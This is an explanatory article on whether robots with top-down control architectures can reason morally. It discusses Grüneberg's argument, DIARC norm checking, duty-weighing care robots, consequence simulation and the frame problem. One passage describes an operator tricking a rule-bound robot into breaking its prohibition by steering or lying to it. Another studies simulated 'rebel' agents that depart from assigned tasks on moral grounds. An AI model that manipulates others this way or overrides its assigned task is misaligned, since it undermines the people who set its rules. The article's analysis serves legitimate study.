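# Top-down robot architectures and the argument that they cannot reason morally or be moral agents

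## The argument and the terms it uses

Researchers in machine ethics try to give robots and computer programs some capacity to take moral considerations into account when they act. One way is to write moral principles into a robot's control software. The software keeps a description of the robot's surroundings, applies the principles to it, and commands the robot's movements accordingly. Engineers call this design a top-down architecture. Philosophers disagree about whether a robot applying a principle in this way is reasoning morally, as a person does, or only carrying out instructions whose moral content comes entirely from the people who wrote them.

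Yale Scientific, reporting on the work of the machine ethicist Wendell Wallach, describes a robot that cares for elderly people, one of whom refuses to take medication. The designers can foresee refusals, so they can program the response directly. Suppose they program the robot to accept a refusal unless missing the dose would endanger the patient, and in that case to call a nurse. A patient refuses a pill that the software classes as a vitamin supplement, so the robot accepts the refusal and leaves. The designers weighed the patient's choice against the risk to her health months earlier, and the robot matched a case to their rule. To an onlooker, though, the robot's response resembles a small moral judgement that respect for her choice outweighed a minor risk to her health. The example raises the question of whether the robot reasoned morally.

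In *The Cultural Impact on Ethics* (2015), Patrick Grüneberg argues that robots with top-down architectures do not reason morally, at least in any meaningful sense. The paper appeared in a journal of Meiji University in Tokyo. Kanazawa University's *Researcher Information* gives the paper's date and lists Grüneberg as an assistant professor at Meiji from April of that year. He is a philosopher by training but also had some engineering experience, having published work with Kenji Suzuki in 2014 on a robot that learns from a human trainer's feedback. He is troubled that robots clearly matter ethically, since they can injure people and change how people live, yet standard ethical theory depends on identifying a moral agent and, on his analysis, there is none. He proposes a relational account, which locates a robot's moral significance in its interactions with people. His argument that robots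 are not moral agents comes before this proposal and does not depend on it.

### Three senses of "robot ethics"

Grüneberg distinguishes several meanings of "robot ethics", drawing on earlier work by Keith Abney and Gianmarco Veruggio. One is the professional ethics of roboticists, which covers the standards that engineers, policy makers and others should meet so that robots do not harm people, as well as questions about legal liability and who gets access to the technology. Another is putting moral rules into a robot's program code so that the robot behaves well. A third concerns self-conscious robots that would reason ethically and choose a moral code for themselves.

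Grüneberg's argument is about moral rules in program code. He leaves out professional ethics because it concerns people, and he leaves out self-conscious robots because he thinks they are completely beyond technical reach. It would not be surprising if a machine without self-awareness could not choose its own values, but it is an open question whether a machine that got all its principles from a programmer might still reason morally with them.

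### Ways of building a moral machine, and kinds of ethical agent

The approaches to building such a machine are usually called top-down, bottom-up and hybrid, the terms in the full title of *Artificial Morality*, by Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach (2005). In a top-down approach, designers write software that applies stated principles. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) mention several candidates, including the utilitarianism of Bentham and Mill, Kant's categorical imperative, the Golden Rule and Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. In a bottom-up approach, the machine's conduct emerges from data and interaction rather than being derived from principles. Designers might use learning algorithms, for instance, or genetic algorithms, which generate many variants of a program and keep the ones that perform best. A hybrid approach combines stated principles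 with learning. A hybrid care robot might start with the principle that refusals count, and learn from nurses' reactions how much weight to give a refusal.

Grüneberg uses the same words slightly differently. In machine ethics they mostly describe where a machine's moral standards come from. He takes his classification from a survey of cognitive architectures, where they describe how control runs through the robot. In a top-down architecture, a planning layer selects the action and the motors carry it out. The two meanings usually go together, since an explicit rule needs some layer of software that can apply it, but a designer could in principle add one handwritten rule to a robot that had learned everything else it does.

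Allen and his co-authors also have a more modest aim than the one Grüneberg attacks. They describe the goal of artificial morality as designing agents that act *as if* they were moral agents. In their later paper, they defer the question of whether a machine can be genuinely ethical, arguing that engineers can work on acceptable behaviour whatever the answer. But they want more than ordinary product safety. They point out that an autonomous system that causes harm in ignorance may be no more blameworthy than a toaster that catches fire, but that this does little to protect the people around it. The system therefore has to recognise possible harms and take them into account when choosing its actions.

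Grüneberg takes up the question that they postponed. His answer still has some connection to behaviour, because it starts from a robot's failure to pick out what matters in a situation, and that failure ought to show in what the robot does.

A scale devised by the Dartmouth philosopher James Moor helps to locate the robots in dispute. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), distinguishes these kinds of ethical agent:

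- An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Even a digital watch qualifies, if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design. A cash machine must pay out the right amount, and it checks that the funds are there.
- An explicit ethical agent identifies and processes ethical information about a variety of situations, and works out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor's example comes from fiction: Asimov's robots, which consult their three laws before acting.
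- A full ethical agent makes ethical judgements and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts that are about something). Normal adult humans are the model case.

The scale is still in use. Czyszczoń (2025) asks whether its categories remain adequate given the European Union's AI Act. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?*, a robot builder uses the scale to ask how close his own robot is to moral agency.

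The care robot with its one rule about refusals is probably an implicit ethical agent, like the cash machine, even though its rule is about respecting a choice. To count as explicit, it would have to treat the patient's choice and health as considerations, and settle conflicts between them in situations its designers had not listed. Moor says that an explicit ethical agent acts *from* ethics, not merely *according to* it. He recommends that robot ethics aim for explicit agents, because full agents are too ambitious a goal and implicit ones are not ambitious enough. He suggests that the best route may be "good old-fashioned AI", in which programmers write a large script that selects the ethically relevant information and processes it into a judgement.

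Grüneberg expects the robot to fail at selecting the relevant information. Moor, who sees a related danger, calls the lack of common-sense knowledge probably the most serious objection to robot ethics, but replies that robots without it might still do well enough in a limited set of situations. Much of their disagreement is over how much Moor concedes with this reply.

### The argument in six steps

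Grüneberg does not number his premises. Set out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Individualistic accounts make an entity a moral agent because of properties that it has itself, and moral reasoning is one of these properties.
2. Designers implement explicit moral rules in top-down architectures.
3. A robot with a top-down architecture cannot determine what is relevant in an open situation, that is, one whose possibilities its designers could not list beforehand.
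4. Such a robot therefore misses the situation's cultural context: the shared meanings, roles and norms that settle what kind of situation it is and what conduct is fitting in it.
5. Meaningful moral reasoning requires a grasp of that context.
6. So these robots do not reason morally in a meaningful sense, and on individualistic accounts they are not moral agents.

Step 1 relies on a pattern of inference that Grüneberg takes from the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh. An entity *e* has a property *p*; anything that has *p* has a moral status *s*; therefore *e* has *s*. Philosophers don't agree on which properties matter, so Grüneberg picks three that come up in discussions of robots. The first is autonomy. On his minimal definition, an agent is autonomous if it generates options, selects among them, and carries out its selection without another agent overriding it. A drone that controls its own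 flight route can meet this definition. The second is responsiveness, his term for the capacity to understand one's conduct and its consequences and so to be held responsible for it. He thinks that no current robot comes close to having this capacity. The third is moral reasoning, which needs careful handling in step 1.

Step 6 follows only if moral reasoning is necessary for moral agency, but the argument as stated makes it only sufficient. If everything with property *p* has status *s*, something without *p* may still have *s*, just as a cat is a mammal without being a dog. Grüneberg says explicitly that autonomy is a necessary condition. For moral reasoning and responsiveness, he says only that an agent with the capacity "fulfills one more criterion". The most natural reading is that an agent must meet every criterion.

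On that reading, he could have argued more briefly that a robot without responsiveness would fail the checklist however it reasoned. The longer argument still has an advantage, because it denies robots moral reasoning, which is what machine ethicists are trying to build. Responsiveness, as he describes it, requires a degree of self-awareness that moral programming does not aim for.

Grüneberg illustrates steps 3 and 4 with a domestic example. People are talking and eating snacks in a room of a private house. The host's child walks in, can tell or at least guess whether this is a birthday party or a funeral, and behaves accordingly. A household robot could do the same only if its programmer had anticipated both events, along with any other gathering the house might host, and defined the sensory signs that distinguish them. Grüneberg treats this as a case of the frame problem. The form that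 concerns him is the problem of how an agent finds what matters in a situation without examining everything it knows. A top-down robot senses, plans and then acts. It plans using a world model, an internal description limited to the features its designers chose to represent. If the model includes "guests present" but not "mourning", a robot that correctly follows the rule "greet guests cheerfully" can behave appallingly at a funeral.

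The paper does not state step 5 as a separate premise, but its argument needs one that connects context with reasoning. Grüneberg grants that a robot's internal processes "might follow some moral principles", observes that they fail to "apprehend the complexity of cultural contexts", and concludes that top-down architectures therefore rule out "meaningful moral reasoning". His earlier account of moral reasoning does not fill the gap. On that account, an agent meets the criterion if it can reason and decide on the basis of one of the major ethical theories. One of these is deontology, the ethics of duty, whose rules he describes as applying in the same way whatever the circumstances. A robot that applied such rules to its world model might seem to qualify. The argument excludes this robot only through the word "meaningful", so it depends on what that word adds.

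### What kind of claim each step makes

Steps 1 and 5 are conceptual. Step 1 describes what a family of philosophical theories holds, so a reader can check it against those theories. Step 5 is a claim about what moral reasoning is, so no experiment on a robot could settle it by itself, although examples of good and bad moral judgement are relevant to it.

Step 2 is an empirical claim about engineering practice if "top-down" describes how control flows through the robot, but it is nearly true by definition if the term means only that the designers started from stated principles.

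Step 3 should also be treated as an empirical claim, tested by putting robots into unscripted situations and seeing whether they respond to the right features. Some of Grüneberg's supporting remarks, such as his reference to an "impossible computational load", are stronger than a test could establish. But he limits his claims in a note to "the current and near-by state of technology", which was that of 2015, so the argument does not show that no machine could ever reason morally. He accepts that more sophisticated agents may exist one day, but declines to discuss them because he fears that doing so would distract from the urgent problems of present robots. He also doubts whether people should want machines that reproduce human moral conflicts. He does not intend the argument to recommend learning systems, since he believes that bottom-up designs face the frame problem too.

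Step 4 is partly a matter of fact, since a given robot either misses the difference between a party and a funeral or doesn't. But saying what else the robot would have to notice, and how much of it would be enough, requires an account of cultural context. Step 6 is subject to the uncertainties of all the other steps. A robot that read social occasions as reliably as the host's child would refute step 3 but not step 5. Someone who rejects step 5 can accept everything Grüneberg says about robots at funerals and still maintain that the robots reason morally but do it badly.

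## How a top-down robot gets from a moral rule to an action

Grüneberg criticizes what happens between a robot's sensors and its motors, which engineers usually describe as a sense-think-act cycle. The robot reads its sensors, updates its world model, generates options, applies a moral test to them, chooses one, and sends commands to its motors, then starts again. The moral test comes fourth, so the robot can apply it only to options that the earlier stages have produced, and only as those stages have described them.

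### One request, followed through the cycle

In *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture*, Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues (2016) work through a kitchen example in which someone asks a robot, "Can you bring me something to cut a tomato?" The robot runs on DIARC, a control architecture for robots that take spoken instructions, which Matthias Scheutz's laboratory at Tufts University uses in its research. The example is a proof of concept rather than a trial with real cooks, but it spells out the steps between rule and action in unusual detail.

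The robot gets its input from a microphone and camera. Language software converts a person's question into a goal, roughly that the person should have something that cuts tomatoes. Literally, the person asked only whether the robot can fetch such a thing, so the designers have to supply rules for recognising polite requests. They also fix the vocabulary the software can use to state goals.

The vision software then searches for objects with a sharp edge. When it finds a knife, it records in the world model that the knife has a sharp edge, with a confidence of 0.95. The model already records that the robot is working in a kitchen, with a confidence of 1. The knife might also be a keepsake that the family never uses. No later stage can take this into account unless the designers have included a term for keepsakes and a way to detect them.

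The software generates options using rules about what people can do with things. Under one rule, a sharp-edged object in a kitchen is something to cut with. The rule has a confidence of 0.8, so the software multiplies 0.95 by 1 by 0.8 and concludes, with a confidence of at least 0.76, that the knife can be used for cutting. A component called the goal manager assembles a script for finding the knife, picking it up and bringing it to the person. Under further rules, the robot should normally hold a knife by the blade, so that the handle faces the other person, but it may hold the handle if the blade is dirty.

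The moral test comes before each action in the script. In this version of DIARC, the software compares the planned scene with scenes in its memory and looks up the moral verdict on the closest match. Sarathy and colleagues give it three scenes: someone comes up behind another person and hits them with a baseball bat, someone surprises a person from behind with flowers, and someone carrying a hot saucepan warns the people they are passing. The robot plans to approach from behind with a knife, saying nothing, and the similarity scores are 0.4465 for the bat, 0.4285 for the flowers and 0.2910 for the saucepan. The bat scene is a moral violation, so the plan fails the test. The software then adds a spoken warning to the script and runs the comparison again. The saucepan scene is now the closest match and its verdict is favourable, so the software sends the commands to the motors.

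The robot does the right thing only because the bat scene scored 0.018 higher than the flowers scene. The procedure allows a plan if the single closest scene is acceptable, so if the flowers scene had scored slightly higher, the robot would have carried a knife up behind someone without warning. Its choice depended on how somebody had described three scenes, what verdicts they had attached, and how the matching program measured similarity. The designers need not write every scene, since the robot can also acquire them through instruction or observation, but each scene still needs a description and a verdict.

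Designers fairly rarely write the moral test as a comparison with stored cases. More often, they write it as a set of prohibitions and obligations, a weighing of duties, or a score for predicted consequences. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues surveyed 48 ethical machines in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) and found that logical reasoning was the most common technique and case-based reasoning was among the least common.

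### Prohibitions and obligations

Deontic logic is a formal language for duties. It extends ordinary logic with an operator O, meaning "it is obligatory that". O(*a*) means that the robot must do *a*, O(not-*a*) means that *a* is forbidden, and the denial of O(not-*a*) means that *a* is permitted. A designer can use this language to write the rule that the robot must not destroy anything, and a program can derive from it that the robot must not destroy this mug.

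DIARC needs only a small part of this language to express the norms in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020). The designers give the robot a list of forbidden actions and a list of forbidden states. The second list is useful because a series of permitted actions can still lead to a bad outcome. In the paper's demonstration, destroying any object is a forbidden action. Fetching objects is generally permitted, but having fetched one particular fragile vase is a forbidden state, perhaps because the robot might break it on the way.

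To apply the test, the software makes a temporary copy of the world model and simulates the proposed action in it. If the simulation involves a forbidden action or state, the software rejects the option and records the reason. It also rejects options that the robot could not physically carry out. Suppose a room contains a plastic vase and a fragile one, and someone says, "Get the vase." The software simulates fetching each, and only the plastic vase passes. The robot says it assumes the person means the plastic one, explains that fetching the other would require a forbidden state, and goes to get the plastic vase. If someone tells the robot to destroy a notebook and there are two, both options fail, and the robot refuses both, citing the prohibition.

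Jackson and Williams designed this procedure because robots that take spoken commands typically ask for clarification of an ambiguous command before making any moral check. If such a robot is told to steal the cash box in an office that has two, it asks whether to steal the green one or the red one. It might refuse later, but by then it has implied that it would steal one of them.

They tested the difference by showing 80 people one of two videos in which a man asks a robot to steal the cash box. In one video the robot asks which box he means, and in the other it refuses to steal either. People who saw the refusal were much less likely to think the robot would regard the theft as permissible, and they were also less likely to regard it as permissible themselves. The Bayes factor for this second result was 18.7, meaning the data were about nineteen times more probable if the refusal lowered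 the ratings than if it made no difference. The participants only watched a single scripted scene. Still, both robots had the same rule against stealing, and viewers judged them differently depending on when the software consulted it.

A list of prohibitions is not enough to choose an action when every option is on it. Scheutz, in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, shows this by trying to repair a simple decision rule, which is to do action *A* in situation *S*. If *A* is wrong in *S*, the designer can add a set of impermissible actions and a check that *A* is not in it. But the robot may then stand still when standing still is also wrong, so the designer adds inaction to the set and has the robot pick the best action outside it. If every action is in the set, the designer might let the robot take the one with the highest utility. But that action may be the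 worst morally unless the utility function already accounts for how serious each wrong is.

Scheutz gives the example of a care robot whose patient wakes up in severe pain and asks for medication. The robot has a goal of keeping her pain as low as possible, but it is also obliged to consult a remote supervisor before giving her any drug, and the wireless connection is down. The drug would be harmless, so she suffers needlessly if the robot waits, but giving it to her would break the rule. In standard deontic logic, two obligations that cannot both be met produce a contradiction, which doesn't help the robot decide which one to set aside. Scheutz thinks a human carer would consider how bad the pain was and whether they could justify the decision to the supervisor afterwards.

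### Weighing duties

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson design their systems around conflicts of this kind. They use the twentieth-century moral philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of a *prima facie* duty, which counts whenever it applies but which a stronger duty can override. They explain how they turned this idea into a program in an interview, *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021).

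One program addresses a common problem in medicine. A health worker has recommended a treatment, a competent adult patient has refused it, and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are respect for the patient's autonomy, nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and beneficence (doing good). Each option gets a score on each duty from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (the fullest satisfaction), with 0 meaning the duty is neither satisfied nor violated. The program then applies the principle that the health worker should challenge the refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence.

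A care robot could use the same principle to decide whether to repeat a medication reminder. Each cell below gives an invented score for repeating the reminder, followed by one for accepting the patient's refusal. If a competent patient refuses because she is misinformed, for example because she wrongly believes yesterday's tablet made her dizzy, accepting her refusal scores +1 for autonomy. Accepting a well-informed refusal scores +2.

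| Refusal | Autonomy | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Total advantage of repeating | Verdict of the principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart tablet, patient misinformed | −1 / +1 | +1 / −1 | +1 / −1 | +2 | Repeat |
| Heart tablet, patient well informed | −1 / +2 | +1 / −1 | +1 / −1 | +1 | Accept |
| Vitamin supplement, patient misinformed | −1 / +1 | 0 / 0 | +1 / −1 | 0 | Accept |

In the first row, repeating the reminder scores 2 points worse on autonomy and 2 points better on each of the other duties, for a net lead of 2. The principle gives the same result, since the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would do some harm. In the second row, repeating the reminder still leads by 1 point, but the principle requires accepting the refusal because the patient's decision is fully her own, regardless of the harm. The Andersons' system therefore does more than add up points,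 and replacing the principle with a sum would make the robot more intrusive. In the last row, the two actions tie on points, and the principle requires accepting the refusal because nobody comes to harm and the loss of benefit is mild.

The scores can also change over time. Suppose the misinformed patient refuses her heart tablet at nine in the morning, when a delay does no harm yet and only slightly reduces the benefit to her. Under the principle, the robot accepts her refusal. By noon the delay has started to do harm, so the score for accepting falls from 0 to −1 on nonmaleficence, and under the same principle the robot now reminds her again. A principle about whether to challenge a refusal can therefore also determine how often the robot does so. The Andersons reported in Scientific American that they had given a robot a principle for timing medication reminders. Anderson, Anderson and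 Berenz later implemented the approach in both a simulated and a real eldercare robot (*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, 2018).

The designers gave the program several cases in which the right answer was clear, and it used inductive logic to derive a general principle that fitted the answers. Under this principle, any harm at all can justify a challenge, but a loss of benefit must be severe to do so. The Andersons point out that Ross also held that duties not to harm weigh more than duties to do good, and nobody had built this ranking into the program. For later healthcare robots, *Towards a principle-based healthcare agent* describes an automated dialogue in which an ethicist's answers also help to identify the relevant features and duties.

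This makes the system a hybrid in the sense used in machine ethics, and Tolmeijer and colleagues classify several of the Andersons' systems that way. It is still top-down in Grüneberg's sense. The program induces the principle beforehand from cases that experts chose and scored. The robot then applies the principle to a description of the situation to determine its action, and it doesn't revise the principle when a patient bursts into tears. Learning from experts' cases is a good answer to the complaint that programmers make up the moral rules. It answers Grüneberg less well, because the program still needs to be told that the patient is misinformed. A person can enter that information for a program that only gives advice, but a robot at the bedside would have to work it out.

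The Andersons say they are aiming to build what Moor calls an explicit ethical agent, and they do not claim to have built a full moral agent. They hold the designers responsible for what the robot does.

### Simulating consequences

Alan Winfield, the robot builder who wrote about Moor's scale on Robohub, is a professor of robotics at the University of the West of England in Bristol. His robot has what he calls a consequence engine, a simulation that runs inside the robot while it is operating. For each possible next action, the engine predicts what will happen to the robot and to the people nearby. The robot then uses hard-coded rules to choose the action that minimises harm. DIARC also simulates actions before allowing them, but it checks whether they break a rule, whereas Winfield's engine compares their predicted outcomes.

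Suppose someone is walking towards an open manhole. The robot could carry on with its errand, stand still, or move into the person's path. The engine simulates all three actions and predicts a fall in the first two, so the rules select the third, even if it means abandoning the errand. The designers don't have to write a rule about manholes, but they do have to program the simulation to predict how people walk, and they have to decide what counts as harm. If the simulation doesn't represent embarrassment, the robot will give no weight to embarrassing someone.

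The method works less well when two people are walking towards two manholes. If the predicted harms are equal, minimising harm gives the robot no reason to help one person first. And if it recalculates as it moves, small changes in its estimates could send it back and forth until it is too late to help either of them. Michael Anderson's solution for duties that are very nearly tied is to pick either one when time runs out. A designer could add that rule here too, but it does not follow from minimising harm.

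Winfield is modest about what his robot has achieved. He quotes the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who read his group's paper and concluded that the robot can attend to consequences, one kind of moral consideration that almost any plausible moral theory takes into account. She distinguished this from the much stronger claim that the robot can choose the right action all things considered. Winfield argues that the robot does reason about ethics, because it models the results of its options and chooses between them by ethical rules. He also calls it an "ethical zombie", compelled to follow those rules and unable to justify its decisions afterwards. Grüneberg would probably agree that the robot is an ethical zombie and say that this undermines the claim that it reasons about ethics.

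*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compares scoring consequences, following prohibitions, and combinations of the two. In the paper, a "rebel" is an agent that departs from its assigned task on moral grounds. The study simulates a rescue vehicle on a 20-by-20 grid with five victims and five hazard zones. A user assigns the vehicle one victim to rescue, and on the way it may come within five cells of someone else who needs help. The vehicle can carry two people at once, and no victim can be rescued after 45 time units. Entering a hazard zone breaks a norm.

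One of the agents decides whether to stop for this extra victim by comparing the value of the current state with the value of the state after the pick-up. The value is

*U* = 100 × (victims rescued) + 50 × (victims on board) − 100 × (victims dead) − hazard exposure − time.

Picking up somebody four safe moves away therefore adds 50 points and subtracts 4. The agent will make this detour unless another victim's deadline passes during those four moves. The calculation stops at the pick-up, so if the detour causes the assigned victim to die ten moves later, the 100 points for that death are not counted. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues call this agent utilitarian, but it ignores any consequences after the pick-up, so its failures should not count for much against utilitarianism.

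Of the other agents, the amoral agent just pursues the assigned victim. The deontic agent does the same but avoids hazard zones. The utilitarian-deontic agent stops for others as long as it can avoid the hazards. The dutiful agent does so only if it can also still reach the assigned victim in time. All of them faced the same 1,000 random scenarios, once with a penalty of five extra time units for each move into a hazard cell and once without. The table gives the results without the penalty.

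| Agent | Stops for others | Avoids hazards | Protects the assigned rescue | Assigned rescues completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 63.3% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | No | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81.1% |

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues emphasise the difference between the last two agents. Both help other people and avoid hazards, but the dutiful agent also has a condition about its assigned victim, which raises the completion rate by about 30 percentage points. It also rescued more people in total, an average of 1.54 per mission against 1.36. This is good evidence that a designer has to add commitment-keeping separately and cannot expect it to result from combining consequences with prohibitions.

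With the time penalty for entering hazard zones, the amoral agent completed only 72.6% of its assigned rescues. The deontic agent completed 81.3%, because going around a hazard was often quicker than going through it. Without the penalty, the amoral agent saved its assigned victim every time, while the deontic agent lost nearly one in five by avoiding zones that were still forbidden but no longer did any damage. A human rescuer would want to know why the zones were off limits before letting somebody die to avoid them. The deontic agent has the norm but not the reason for it, so it avoids the zones in both conditions.

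### How narrow the tests are

The rescue agents' rules refer explicitly to victims, hazard zones and movement. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues say that designers would need to write new rules for any other task. This narrowness is typical of the field, though the surveys show that it takes different forms.

Nearly three-quarters of the papers that Tolmeijer and colleagues examined offered general proposals for building ethical machines, not limited to a domain such as medicine or driving, but over half had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. Of the rest, about half tested the system against some standard, such as the judgements of experts or ordinary people, and half offered a formal proof. Only about a quarter used a robot, real or simulated.

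The figure that matters most for Grüneberg's argument is that only 27% of the systems processed their input automatically. For the others, somebody had to prepare the case first, for instance by translating it into logical statements or numbers. That person decided which facts to include, which Grüneberg considers the hard part of the job. Sensible verdicts on prepared cases therefore show that a system can apply a principle, but not that it could have prepared the cases itself.

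A smaller and later review, Hajdas's bachelor's thesis *How suited are cognitive architectures for implementing moral reasoning?* (Delft University of Technology, 2025), reaches a similar conclusion. It covers nine systems built on software frameworks that model human thought. Only one system ran on a physical robot. The systems generally chose from a few options that their designers had programmed, and in one study the only decision was which of two coloured keys to fetch. No two studies used the same framework, and none used a shared benchmark, so it is hard to tell whether one approach works better than another.

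### What these systems do well

Within these limits, one strength of these systems is consistency. In the rescue study, the three agents with a rule against entering hazard zones never entered one, in 1,000 scenarios with the time penalty and 1,000 without it. The Andersons' principle likewise produces the same answer at the start and end of a night shift if the scores are the same. Consistency is only as good as the rule, as the deontic agent's lost victims show, but a care home might reasonably want a robot that treats a refusal the same way whichever resident refuses.

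People can also inspect the robot's reasons. The Andersons' principle about refusals fits in a sentence, so a nurse who has never programmed can read it and object that it gives too little weight to severe harm when a patient is well informed. When DIARC rejects a command, it records which prohibition was responsible and can state it in words. Hajdas found that researchers were optimistic about this feature of their systems even when they admitted that the experiments were small. Making a system explain its output takes some extra work, and only about 35% of the systems that Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed did so.

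Finally, designers can sometimes prove that a system will stay within certain limits. In model checking, for example, a program examines every state that a model of the system can reach and confirms that none violates a given specification. For DIARC's fragile vase, this could in principle prove that the robot will never accept a plan that involves fetching the object labelled "object3". This is a stronger assurance than any number of successful trials could give, but it does not show that the robot's camera has attached the label to the right vase.

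## The frame problem and the question of what is morally relevant

A robot's moral principle, like the proof about the vase, is only as good as the description it is applied to. Grüneberg argues that top-down robots cannot produce adequate descriptions in open situations because of the frame problem. Computer scientists coined this name for a technical problem in logic, which they have largely solved. Philosophers later applied it to the broader problem of finding what is relevant in a situation. Grüneberg's argument depends on the broader problem, so progress on the technical one does not refute him.

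### The technical frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the technical problem in 1969, when they were trying to represent a changing world in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with two actions, painting and moving. For each action, a designer writes an effect axiom stating what the action changes:

- After Paint(*x*, *c*), object *x* has colour *c*.
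- After Move(*x*, *p*), object *x* is at position *p*.

Suppose a robot paints a red chair blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. Anyone would conclude that there is now a blue chair in the garden, but the axioms prove only that the chair is in the garden. They leave open the possibility that moving a chair changes its colour. To close the gap, the designer has to add frame axioms, which state what each action leaves alone:

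- Moving *x* does not change its colour.
- Painting *x* does not change its position.

Two extra axioms are easy to add, but the number grows quickly. If there are *M* actions and *N* properties, and each action changes *k* properties, the designer needs *M* × *k* effect axioms and *M* × (*N* − *k*) frame axioms. Most actions change very few properties, so the number of frame axioms is close to *M* × *N*.

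| Actions | Properties | Properties changed by each action | Effect axioms | Frame axioms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 20 | 2 | 20 | 180 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 5 | 500 | 99,500 |

Nearly all of the 99,500 frame axioms in the last row would be too obvious for anyone to want to write down. In *Frame Problem*, Lormand (1998) gives the example that selling a lamp does not switch it off.

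The usual remedy is to assume by default that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. An exception, such as the robot moving the chair into a vat of paint, must override this default. Classical logic cannot express such a default, because adding a premise to a classical argument never removes a conclusion. Researchers therefore developed non-monotonic logics, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion.

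Getting the defaults right was difficult, as the Yale shooting problem shows. Fred is alive, a gun is loaded, time passes, and then someone fires the gun at Fred. By default, living things stay alive and loaded guns stay loaded, but here one of these assumptions has to fail. If a program simply assumes as few changes as possible, the obvious story, in which Fred dies, ranks no higher than one in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait.

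Raymond Reiter found a way to stay within classical logic. The designer writes one axiom for each property instead of one for each pairing of an action with a property. For example, a chair is blue after an action if the action painted it blue, or if it was already blue and the action did not paint it another colour. The thousand properties in the table would then need about a thousand axioms. As Lormand points out, this requires the bold assumption that the designer knows every possible cause of each change. If the designer forgot that dipping the chair in a vat of paint can also change its colour, the robot will go on believing that the chair is blue after it has been dipped.

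The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical frame problem as more or less solved, since several workable methods exist. But a solution only lets the robot work out which facts stay the same after an action. A household robot could know that carrying a cake into a room does not change what the guests are wearing, and still not recognize that their mourning clothes are a reason not to sing.

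### The relevance problem

In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett introduces the broader problem with a story about three robots. The first has to rescue its spare battery from a room containing a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out. The robot knew the bomb was on the wagon too, but it had not worked out that pulling the wagon out would also bring out the bomb.

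The designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes just after the robot has proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. So they build a third robot, which labels each implication relevant or irrelevant and ignores the irrelevant ones. The bomb goes off while this robot is still outside the room, adding to a list of thousands of implications it must ignore.

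The last robot fails because it has to examine each implication before it can dismiss it as irrelevant. Better information would not have helped. Dennett imagines a robot that has the correct probability for every effect of its actions, including a probability of 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon as the wagon moves. The robot still has to find that figure among all the others in time to use it. It needs a way to ignore most of what it knows while still noticing the bomb.

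Jerry Fodor, another philosopher of mind, argued that no one can say in advance what might turn out to be relevant, which would make the problem harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a robot taking a cup out of a cupboard to show how relevance varies. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup can now be filled, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf under the cup is now exposed. A designer could write rules stating what is relevant in each context, but then the robot has to recognise which context it is in. According to Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI, it can do so only by picking out relevant features and interpreting them in a broader context, which it must also recognise. He concludes that the designer faces a regress.

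Fast computers do not obviously help. A search engine needs only a fraction of a second to find every web page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but someone first has to think of searching for that combination.

Some AI researchers object that philosophers use the name of a technical problem for something else. Hayes complained that Fodor "doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". Lormand (1990), in *Framing the frame problem*, agrees that the philosophers' versions resemble the original only superficially, and adds that slight variations on familiar AI methods easily solve them. If he is right, step 3 of Grüneberg's argument is doubtful. But Lormand is more cautious in his later article. There he describes the philosophers' challenges as ones that somebody has to meet if computation is to explain human thought, and mentions heuristic search (search guided by rules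 of thumb) and theories of memory as proposals for meeting them.

A thought experiment in Gordon Briggs's *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* shows why the relevance problem matters for machine ethics in particular. A robot's only moral rule forbids it to knock down a tower of drinks cans that does not belong to its operator. When the operator orders it to knock down a red tower that belongs to somebody else, the robot refuses. The operator then steers the robot to face the red tower and tells it to go straight ahead, and it crashes into the cans.

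The designers can add the fact that driving into a tower destroys it, but the red tower might be hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower might topple onto it. The operator can also lie and claim that the robot's camera is faulty and the tower is really green, or that the owner has just given the tower away. If the designers make the robot distrust everyone who gives a forbidden order, it becomes useless to an honest person who forgot which tower was whose. In all these cases, the robot correctly applies the same moral rule to the facts it has. Its mistakes come from having the wrong facts or failing to see what follows from them.

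### A birthday party or a funeral

Grüneberg's own example is a household robot that walks in on a birthday party or a funeral. This case requires less ingenuity because nobody is trying to deceive the robot. Guests talk and eat at both events, so the programmer has to find other features that tell them apart. Here are some that the robot might detect.

| What the robot detects | What it usually suggests | How it could mislead |
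|---|---|---|
| Black clothes | Funeral | The guests have dressed up for an evening party |
| Candles | Birthday | The family has lit them in memory of the dead |
| A framed photograph of an old man | Funeral | He is turning eighty and is in the next room |
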